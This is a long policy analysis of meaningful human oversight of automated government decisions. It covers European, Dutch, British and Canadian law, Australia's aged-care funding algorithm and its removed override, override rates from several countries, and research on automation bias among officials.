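Article 14 is unusual for a law because it names a psychological bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. But it only requires that officials be able to stay aware of this bias, and an official who has read a warning about it may still over-rely on the system. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their face or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police and migration authorities where two checks would be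 disproportionate.

Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. The Act sets no limit on how many cases an official may handle in a day, and it leaves agencies free to organise their own staff.

Article 22 is broader in one respect. It covers any automated processing of personal data, so it could apply even to a hand-written rule like Robodebt's.

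### Dutch, British and Canadian rules

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has the most practical guidance on what officials need. The AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the guidance, which is for organisations designing human intervention that is more than symbolic. It covers the reviewer, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance, and includes time pressure and a confusing screen among the possible reasons a review fails. The *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several respondents to the consultation asked about the document's legal status, and others asked what counts as a "decision".

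On that second question, the AP had said in its advice on risk selection that agencies do not need a specific law to select cases with software, provided they have examined the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Ministers had to answer questions from parliament about this view after the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt discussed it in an article (Van Marum and Struycken, 2025).

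The timing of human involvement matters. In a letter about selection tools used by the tax authority (Belastingdienst), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2025) required meaningful human intervention before any significant effects follow. An official who reads a file before asking for a payslip could satisfy this. If a flag led straight to a home visit, as some did in Rotterdam, the agency responsible would have to argue that the visit, which can include a search of the bathroom, is not a significant effect. The Belastingdienst acknowledged the AP's concern that human intervention was sometimes missing after a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet prove it had taken place. It needs that proof because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate their compliance.

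In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers may make regulations on which cases count. This closes the rubber-stamp loophole more directly than the SCHUFA judgment did.

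However, the same Act reduces the consequences of failing the test. Since February 2026 an organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describing this as a move from a prohibition "to a right of challenge with safeguards".

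The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A review on appeal therefore comes too late to make the original decision a human one. The ICO (2026) also found that organisations were applying the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe's law firm note *AI and recruitment* said final guidance was due later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow.

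Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision only at its top two impact levels. It requires training for the staff who oversee a system, but its rule on final decisions does not specify how thoroughly they must review a case. Its other protections still apply when an official decides. At the impact levels where notice is required, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires it when a system makes a decision "in whole or in part". This avoids the European problem, where a person can lose the right to an explanation because an official was involved.

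### Five conditions

These rules have enough in common to support a single test. An official's involvement is meaningful if that official has all five of the following:

| Condition | What it means in practice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The official can change the outcome before it takes effect | 2018 European guidelines, AI Act, UK guidance |
| Competence | The official understands the benefit rules and the system's weaknesses | 2018 guidelines, AI Act, Canada's training duty |
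| Information | The official sees the person's file and what drove the score | 2018 guidelines and, for the system itself, AI Act |
| Time | The official can read the file and ask for missing evidence | Dutch guidance; arguably "support" in the AI Act |
| Freedom from penalty | Disagreeing with the system does not damage the official's targets or career | Implied by authority |

The last condition has the weakest legal basis because none of the statutes mentions it. But if a manager counts every override as a missed savings target, officials will soon learn not to use their authority to override.

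Strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another. For example, giving an official an hour per file does not help if the official cannot change the result. Meeting all five conditions shows only that an official is able to disagree. Under the SCHUFA judgment, it also matters whether decisions in fact follow the score, so an assessor needs to examine both the working conditions and a sample of decisions.

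### Four hard cases

Suppose the city gives its officials two minutes per file to save time. They could get through 2,000 flags in about 67 hours, compared with 667 hours at twenty minutes each. Two minutes may be enough to see whether a form is missing, but not to compare a year of payslips with a tax record. If the officials nearly always confirm the flag, a court could treat the score as the decision under Article 22. Under the AI Act, a claimant would have to argue that "support" includes enough time. The city would have the easiest defence under Canada's rule, because a human made the final decision.

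An official who sees only the score fails the information condition, however much time the city allows. The SCHUFA judgment also applies most easily here, since the official has nothing else to draw on. British law supports the same conclusion, because the decision rests entirely on profiling. The AI Act is less clear, because Article 14 is about understanding the system, and an official could know all about the model's error rates without knowing anything about the claimant. With the British model for benefit advances, by contrast, officials see the request but not the score.

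In other offices the official may correct the inputs but not the output. That helps if the computer has the wrong employer or counts the same wages twice. It would not have fixed Robodebt's central error, because the software would have averaged the corrected income as well. Because the official has no authority to change the output, the decision is probably still automated under Article 22, and a Canadian department would struggle to call it a human decision. The AI Act is less clear, since it requires that officials be able to override the output only where that is appropriate.

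An agency can have a good reason to withhold the power to override. If the law grants a fixed sum per child, an official who changed a correctly calculated payment would break the law. The agency should then admit that the decision is automated and rely on a law that authorises it. According to the SCHUFA judgment, such a law must still let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

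Finally, a benefits office might let software approve claims and send only the proposed refusals to an official. Staff would then review the decisions where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone, and their review may satisfy all five conditions. But Article 22 covers decisions with legal effects whether they are good or bad for the person, so the automatic approvals would still need a legal basis. In Canada, a system at the top two levels could not issue the approvals alone. The UK's general rule also covers favourable decisions, but its separate rule for police and other law enforcement bodies covers only decisions with adverse effects.

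An approval can also refuse part of what a person asked for. If the software grants ten hours of care a week to someone who asked for twenty, the office may record the claim as approved and never show it to an official. To protect that person, the office would have to send every award that falls short of the request to an official.

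## Whether officials can and do override the system

Authority to override the system is the first of the five conditions for meaningful involvement. It benefits a claimant only if officials use it in cases the system got wrong. An agency can permit overrides that nobody makes, or record many overrides that correct few mistakes. In Australia's home-care program, officials have had no power since November 2025 to change the funding level an algorithm sets.

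### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first see an assessor, who asks about their health, mobility and living situation. The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which includes 11 standard clinical tests to use as needed. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level under the Support at Home program, and another sets their priority in the queue. A second official, the assessment delegate, signs the decision. According to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate hearing, a complex assessment can take three hours, and about 24% of assessments take place by phone.

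The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, set out its three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second how well their current help meets their needs, and the third "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others like it. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations in the third, so people could not work out their own funding level from the published law.

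Senator David Pocock said the algorithm had underrated the needs of one of his constituents, Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. The man had very poor sight but could reach the toilet because he knew his house well. He could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. The algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and put him at level two, but Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. His daughter moved in and used up her long-service leave while he waited for a reassessment. This is a politician's account of a single case, but it shows how accurate answers can still lead to a poor result. An assessor could have described the problem in the free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use them.

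### The override that assessors lost

Assessors had expected to be able to correct such results. They could override the tool in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people, and early guidance promised the same power for the real system. The government decided to remove that power while preparing the 2024–25 budget. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that officials later told a Senate hearing nobody had consulted care providers or consumer groups before the decision.

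The department told assessors very late, with a new edition of their manual coming out on 31 October 2025, the day before the program started. Managers also phoned the assessment organisations with prepared talking points. The override button stayed on the screen, but assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use it to move someone from level three to level four. Anyone who pressed it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations when managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

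The department based the ban on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each funding level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that this section does not mention overrides. The objection is weak, because a rule can leave officials no choice simply by fixing the criteria for each level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed with the department that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result. A more permissive manual would therefore not have been enough to restore the power to override.

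At the hearing, Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that delegates check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. She said that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. The department could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

From 29 June 2026, delegates could send an assessment back for correction if it contained a clear input error, SBS News reported. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised the new editing function as inefficient and a way to avoid harder questions about the tool. An assessor who is sure that someone needs level four could also be tempted to go back and choose answers that produce that level. The person would get the right care,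 but the record would be false, and the department uses such records to refine the algorithm.

### What the review requests show

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to review it. Requests rose steeply after the IAT became mandatory. Liao counts 989 since then, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. SBS News gives 178 for the earlier year and reports that the total had reached 989 by March 2026, which would mean the requests were made in about five months. If assessments were running at the half a million a year that the minister has since forecast, only a small minority asked for a review, probably about one in 200 of those assessed. But people who need more care are often ill or exhausted, and many may not have asked.

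By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 are unexplained. The department changed 22% of all the decisions in finalised cases, but 59% of those it either affirmed or changed. The second figure is a better measure of the quality of the decisions it examined.

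Earlier counts looked much worse for applicants. The Nationals' press release *Labor's scandalous aged care failings called out* said that only five of 678 requests had succeeded by 24 February, compared with 36% of reviews in an earlier period. This comparison is misleading if most of the 678 were still undecided, which seems likely. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests and finalised only 181, changing the decision in 24.

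None of these percentages measures how often the algorithm is wrong. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules, so they can fix a wrong answer about someone's mobility but not a formula that gives too little weight to blindness. If so, Pocock's constituent could have lost his review even though the result was wrong.

### The Ombudsman's report and the case for consistency

In September 2025, two months before the new program began, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report on another agency's handling of a complaint. It explains why agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. The Ombudsman's office opened an investigation of the IAT in April 2026 and reported on 26 October 2026.

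The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The public could not tell how answers turned into results, and the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and having a body audit them. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official was probably right about the mathematics, but experts need to see the equations to examine them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce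 results.

The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. It gives strong grounds for criticising how the department ran the system, but it cannot show that assessors would have done better. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has supplied more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These are enough to establish a problem, but because they were gathered from complaints, they cannot show how common it is.

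The department's figures overstate the evidence that its algorithm is accurate. It cites 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports that no outside expert audited the final algorithm's results. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, argued that validation at many points along the way connected the final version to the earlier work, but said it was hard to tell whether it was "97 per cent the same" as the one tested.

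An outside firm, Taylor Fry, examined the 2023 trial data, mainly to assess whether it could support a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. The firm said it was prudent to run such a system for a while before funding depended on it. Its review did not cover whether the system would be good enough to replace the human decision-maker. Very few participants took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial. Fewer than 3% took the depression and incontinence tests, probably because few met the criteria, so there was little data on how those results related to people's needs. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tests are combined.

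The department's best argument is that human judgment had also produced unfair results. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that people with similar needs had received very different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors put about 20–25% of home-care recipients at the old system's highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need may explain part of this gap, but probably not all. Unspent funds in the old program had reached A$4 billion, which Pugh took as a sign that some people got more than they needed.

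This supports a standard starting point more than a ban on departing from it. The department already asks for reasons when assessors use the override button, and it could publish how often each organisation departs from the algorithm, then investigate the outliers. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, welcomes standardisation but told SBS News that errors were inevitable and assessors should be able to override them. Cost may also be a reason for the ban. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) concluded that many of the program's design features also ration care and limit spending. Spending would be harder to limit if assessors could raise people's funding levels.

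### What the Senate did, and the route from January

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens had sponsored it with the opposition Coalition and Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The bill then stalled without becoming law.

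The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee, which had been examining the whole program and had a reporting date of 24 November (*Support at Home Program*), took the same side. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. Yesil, a doctor, points out that an override would leave the flawed scoring in place. Assessors would have to catch the same error with each new client, and some would miss it.

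The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports that the government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, but not the one for a broad override. The government preferred to make exceptions. In June it created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently they needed help. A broader route starts on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, and if a departmental delegate agrees, the department will use what the minister, Sam Rae, calls "an alternate clinically informed approach".

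The new route lets assessors object, but a delegate who has probably never met the older person makes the decision. The route does little for people with ordinary conditions who get a wrong result. Its effect will depend on how delegates interpret "complex" and on whether the department publishes how many requests they refuse.

Rae maintains that there has "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. But that person does the assessment before the calculation, and oversight of the result has to come afterwards. Rae also says the median wait for an assessment has fallen to under a month, from as long as ten months under the old system. The typical improvement is smaller than this suggests, because the comparison sets a median against an extreme. The national auditor put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, excluding hospital assessments. A standard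 calculation can also be fast whether or not assessors may correct it.

### How often officials override

Other governments let officials depart from the system's output, but few publish how often this happens. The best-known figures come from different years and measure different things.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute should have specified the data the software used, and the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

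In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend or become violent, and the result informs decisions on leave and parole. In 2021 the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that staff departed from the tool's output in 3.2% of cases. The Spanish audit organisation Eticas questioned the tool's reliability in 2024, which makes the low override rate look less reassuring.

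Spanish police use VioGén when someone, usually a woman, reports violence by a partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the person gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. An external audit by Eticas in 2022 reported that officers kept the software's result in 95% of cases. The other 5% were all increases, so the audit's figure doesn't reflect how often the software overstated the risk. Understating the risk is the more serious error. In 2024 the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom the software had rated at low or negligible risk. Officers could have raised those ratings, but the figure doesn't show how many they should have recognised as wrong, because thousands of women with the same ratings were not killed. In January 2025 Spain introduced VioGén 2, which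 dropped the lowest risk level, so the 95% figure comes from a version that police no longer use.

American judges have been much more willing to disagree. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, they departed from the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool 85% of the time, according to a study that the Chicago Sun-Times reported in 2016. The decision itself has since changed, because Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for lower-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed how judges set bail, but that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

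Officials do not always defer to a computer. Judges may override it more readily than job-centre clerks, because judges are independent and used to deciding for themselves, while clerks answer to a manager and have a queue of people to see. Override rates also depend on what counts as an override. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone but adds a condition, that may or may not be counted. None of these rates includes officials who change an answer on the form to get the result they want, which may be the most common way to disagree when an agency discourages open overrides.

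### How to read an override rate

Even an accurate override rate is of little use until someone checks which flags officials dismissed. In the city example, the model flags 2,000 benefit recipients, of whom 600 have been overpaid and 1,400 have not. If officials override 100 flags and are right about 80 of them, they have corrected only 5.7% of the 1,400 wrong flags. They have also wrongly cleared 3.3% of the 600 people who were overpaid.

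For comparison, officials who overrode 100 flags at random would be right about 70 times, because 70% of the flags are wrong.

| | Overrides | Wrong flags dismissed (of 1,400) | Correct flags dismissed (of 600) | Precision of remaining flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Officials choose at random | 100 | 70 (5%) | 30 (5%) | 30% |
| Officials in the example | 100 | 80 (5.7%) | 20 (3.3%) | 30.5% |
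| A more effective office | 900 | 840 (60%) | 60 (10%) | 49.1% |

Random overrides dismiss the same share of wrong and correct flags. Officials show skill only if they dismiss a larger share of the wrong ones, and the gap in the example is small. The gap is probably not due to luck, because random overrides would produce 80 or more correct overrides only about 2% of the time. But 1,320 people who were paid correctly still face an investigation, and the remaining flags are hardly more reliable than before.

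The more effective office overrides 45% of flags and removes most of the model's false alarms, though a manager who looked only at the override rate might suspect its staff of ignoring the model. Its staff also dismiss 60 correct flags, three times as many as the other office. Compared with that office, they spare 760 more people who were wrongly flagged but miss 40 more overpayments. This is easily worthwhile if the city stops payments straight away, but less clearly so if it only asks for a payslip.

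In practice the city would not know these numbers, because it usually closes a case once an official dismisses the flag, without finding out whether the dismissal was right. This is known as the selective labels problem. To fill in the table, a second team would have to investigate a random sample of dismissed and confirmed flags without knowing the first decision. The city should also sample people the model didn't flag, because an official can correct the model by opening a case as well as by closing one.

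### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see whether officials notice when a score is wrong. When someone phones the county's child-protection hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also shown the screener a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

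After the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), recalculated the scores and compared them with those displayed. They found that screeners' decisions had changed after the tool arrived, so screeners were not ignoring it. But screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

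The result is valuable because it comes from real decisions by experienced staff who had not been told about the fault. It shows that people can use a score and still correct some of its mistakes. Unlike an official who sees only a number, the screeners had also spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had something to compare the score with.

The study does not show that officials catch most errors. Its benchmark was the score the tool should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction and may be wrong about a particular child. The fault was also fairly easy to detect, since screeners often had access to the records the tool had misread. If the tool had worked as designed but overestimated the risk in poor families because the county holds more records on them, the displayed score would have matched the benchmark, and the study could not have shown whether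 screeners noticed the overestimate.

### Testing officials with planted errors

An agency can test its officials without waiting for a real fault by planting errors, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The city could take 200 old cases in which a thorough investigation has established the truth. It would attach a wrong flag to 100 people who had been paid correctly, and leave a correct flag on 100 who had been overpaid. It would then mix these cases, unmarked, into the officials' ordinary work. If officials dismissed 60 of the wrong flags, the city could estimate that they catch about 60% of such errors, give or take ten percentage points. The other 100 cases would show how often officials dismiss correct flags, which matters because an official who dismissed every flag would catch all the wrong ones.

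The city must stop the test cases before they affect anyone, so that no real person receives a demand for money because of an experiment. It should also tell staff that tests take place, without saying when, and use the results to judge the process instead of punishing individuals. Officials who feared being caught out by a test might override more flags than usual, and the test would no longer measure their normal work.

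The kinds of error in the test cases matter as much as the number. One case might contain another person's wages, which an official could spot from the employer's name. Another might contain an averaged income like Robodebt's, which an official who had learned to treat such figures as correct would probably pass, however carefully they read the file. A third might leave out something the form has no question about, like the poor eyesight of Pocock's constituent. An office could catch nearly all errors of the first kind and none of the others, so the city should report each kind separately.

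Australia could not run this test on funding levels today, because a delegate who spotted a planted error in the calculation would have no power to correct it. It could instead give several clinicians the same completed assessments, including the free-text notes, and ask each to choose a funding level without seeing the algorithm's result. Pocock complained that the department had never done such a comparison. Each case would need several clinicians because assessors disagreed widely under the old system, so one clinician's opinion would be an unreliable benchmark. If the clinicians mostly agreed with each other but not with the algorithm, the case for an override would be very strong. If they disagreed with each other as much as with the algorithm, the department's argument for consistency would look stronger than it does now. An independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms,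 due to report in the first half of 2027, could include this comparison.

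## Automation bias and selective adherence among officials

A test with planted errors shows how often officials confirm wrong flags, but not why. The officials may have been in a hurry, or the files may have held nothing that contradicted the flags. They may also have trusted the software over evidence they could have checked, which psychologists call automation bias. Researchers have found much clearer evidence of this bias in simulated cockpits than in government work, partly because they have tested the two settings very differently.

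### Two kinds of error

Automation bias means following an automated output despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two resulting errors. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong output without checking it or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system did not report it.

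In the city example, the model wrongly flags 1,400 benefit recipients and misses 400 who have been overpaid. An official makes a commission error by confirming a wrong flag even though the correct payslips are in the file. An official makes an omission error if, while updating the address of one of the 400, they overlook a second employer in the file because there is no flag. Most of the 400 will escape notice simply because the city never asks anyone to open their files.

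An official can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose an official working alone is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, a system is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when the system is right and the official wrong (0.8 × 0.3, or 24% of cases) or the other way round (0.2 × 0.7, or 14%). The system is therefore right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, about 63%. An official who knew nothing else about the case would do best to follow the system, and would still be wrong in 37% of the disagreements. That trust is justified, but it becomes automation bias if the official had evidence that the system was wrong this time, or could easily have found it, and followed the system anyway.

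Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of correct advice because it comes from a machine. Some researchers use the term for any rejection of correct advice, which makes aversion look more common than it is. Officials may also show selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. This can occur even when their average rate of agreement with the algorithm is reasonable.

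### The flight experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in the 1990s, when airlines were handing more of a pilot's work to computers. In one of the experiments in the NASA report, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and said which button to press. The experimenters told them that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

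The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the monitor, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Their general doubts evidently did not make them check the gauges at the right moment. Those who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

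The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which apparently describes the same experiment, reports that the unaided group performed better. In the NASA report, that group did better on the events the monitor missed but worse overall. A benefits office could face the same trade-off if a tool improved its average accuracy but caused mistakes that officials would not have made alone.

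In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Neither a second person nor an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. The effect of teaching modestly supports the AI Act's requirement that officials be able to remain aware of automation bias. The result for pairs is less relevant to the Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, because the Act requires them to confirm it separately and these students shared a task.

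Airline pilots also made such errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers had them fly scenarios in which the automation created opportunities for both kinds. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing instrument readings that they had expected but that never appeared. An agency should therefore be careful about relying on an official's later account of why a flag seemed right.

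Skitka then tried to find out whether people saw the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or never looked. In three further studies, students read about a conflict between a computer and ordinary gauges in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station. The text gave both readings and stated how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that participants in the simulator had probably acted without checking the gauges. If so, an experiment that shows people the contrary evidence removes the main opportunity for automation bias.

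### Would they have obeyed a person?

The flight experiments did not test whether the students would have obeyed a human co-pilot who gave the same wrong instructions. If they would have, their commission errors came from a general willingness to take advice, whether from a person or a machine. Following wrong advice is automation bias in the strict sense only if people would have followed the same advice less often from a human.

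What an agency should do depends on whether officials defer specifically to machines or to any number presented with confidence. Replacing a risk score with a consultant's rating would help only in the first case. The distinction makes no difference to a claimant who loses a benefit, and the AI Act's wording covers any excessive reliance on a system.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared responses to algorithmic and human advice in three Dutch experiments. Participants imagined sitting on a school board and choosing which of three new teachers' contracts not to renew. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had.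 Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

| Date and participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020, 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
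| March 2020, 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| February 2021, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that participants followed the algorithm more than they followed the consultants. The intervals for the first two experiments include 1, so the small differences could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants.

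These results suggest that people in this setting are unlikely to defer much more to an algorithm than to a consultant, though they could defer slightly more. Combining the first two experiments gave an odds ratio of 1.07, with an interval reaching 1.48. At that upper limit, about 15% of people would follow an algorithm if 10.5% would follow a consultant.

The civil servants' distrust may have been a reaction to the childcare benefits affair. They answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over it, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that was not significant.

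The experiments also made automation bias hard to detect. The written evaluation appeared right beside the score, as in Skitka's later studies, and more than three-quarters of participants sided with the evaluation. The task had no correct answer either, so a participant who dismissed a teacher because of a score described as 95% accurate may have been justified in trusting the score.

### The West Point cadets

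An experiment in which each question had a correct answer produced a similar result. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice could be right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task three years earlier. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had some university education.

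When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer at an adjusted rate of 8.3% and the public at 18.2%. The rates across all trials with AI advice in those rounds, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right.

The paper calls these switches automation bias, but participants showed little sign of trusting AI more than humans. Counting all changes of answer, right or wrong, cadets switched in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. The public switched in 12.1% and 11.1% of cases, and neither difference was significant. Cadets paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested, switching in 8.5% of cases when it had been and 4.6% when it had not, which is a sensible way to treat advice from any source.

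Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These rates are much too high, because they seem to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The cadets' results suggest that undue reluctance to accept correct advice was much less common than the published rate implies. In the easier rounds, they had 516 trials with AI advice, which should have been correct in about 258. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did equally well in these trials, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258 and needed to switch in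 only about 59. They switched in 29, or roughly half. By the same reckoning, when the advice was wrong, they gave up a right answer in 20 of about 199 cases, or one in ten. Cadets may well have been too reluctant to accept correct advice at times, but some may have relied on their own judgement without being averse to algorithms.

The researchers think that military training and experience with AI may explain why cadets accepted less wrong advice. Skill at the task could be another reason, since members of the public had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft, barely better than chance. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Timing could also have contributed, because the cadets were surveyed in 2025 and the public in 2022, when the public had much less experience of AI. The experiment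 could not detect omission errors, since participants had no chance to correct an answer when no advice arrived.

### Advice that confirms an official's own view

Experienced officials usually have an opinion before they see a recommendation. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) studied how this affected 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three realistic accounts of a crime and received recommendations from a mock AI system on how to close off the surrounding area. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation.

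The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own judgement. Selten and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Explanations had no effect on the officers' trust. Selten and colleagues point out that such officers could correct a faulty system, but if they were prejudiced, even a fair system would have difficulty changing their decisions.

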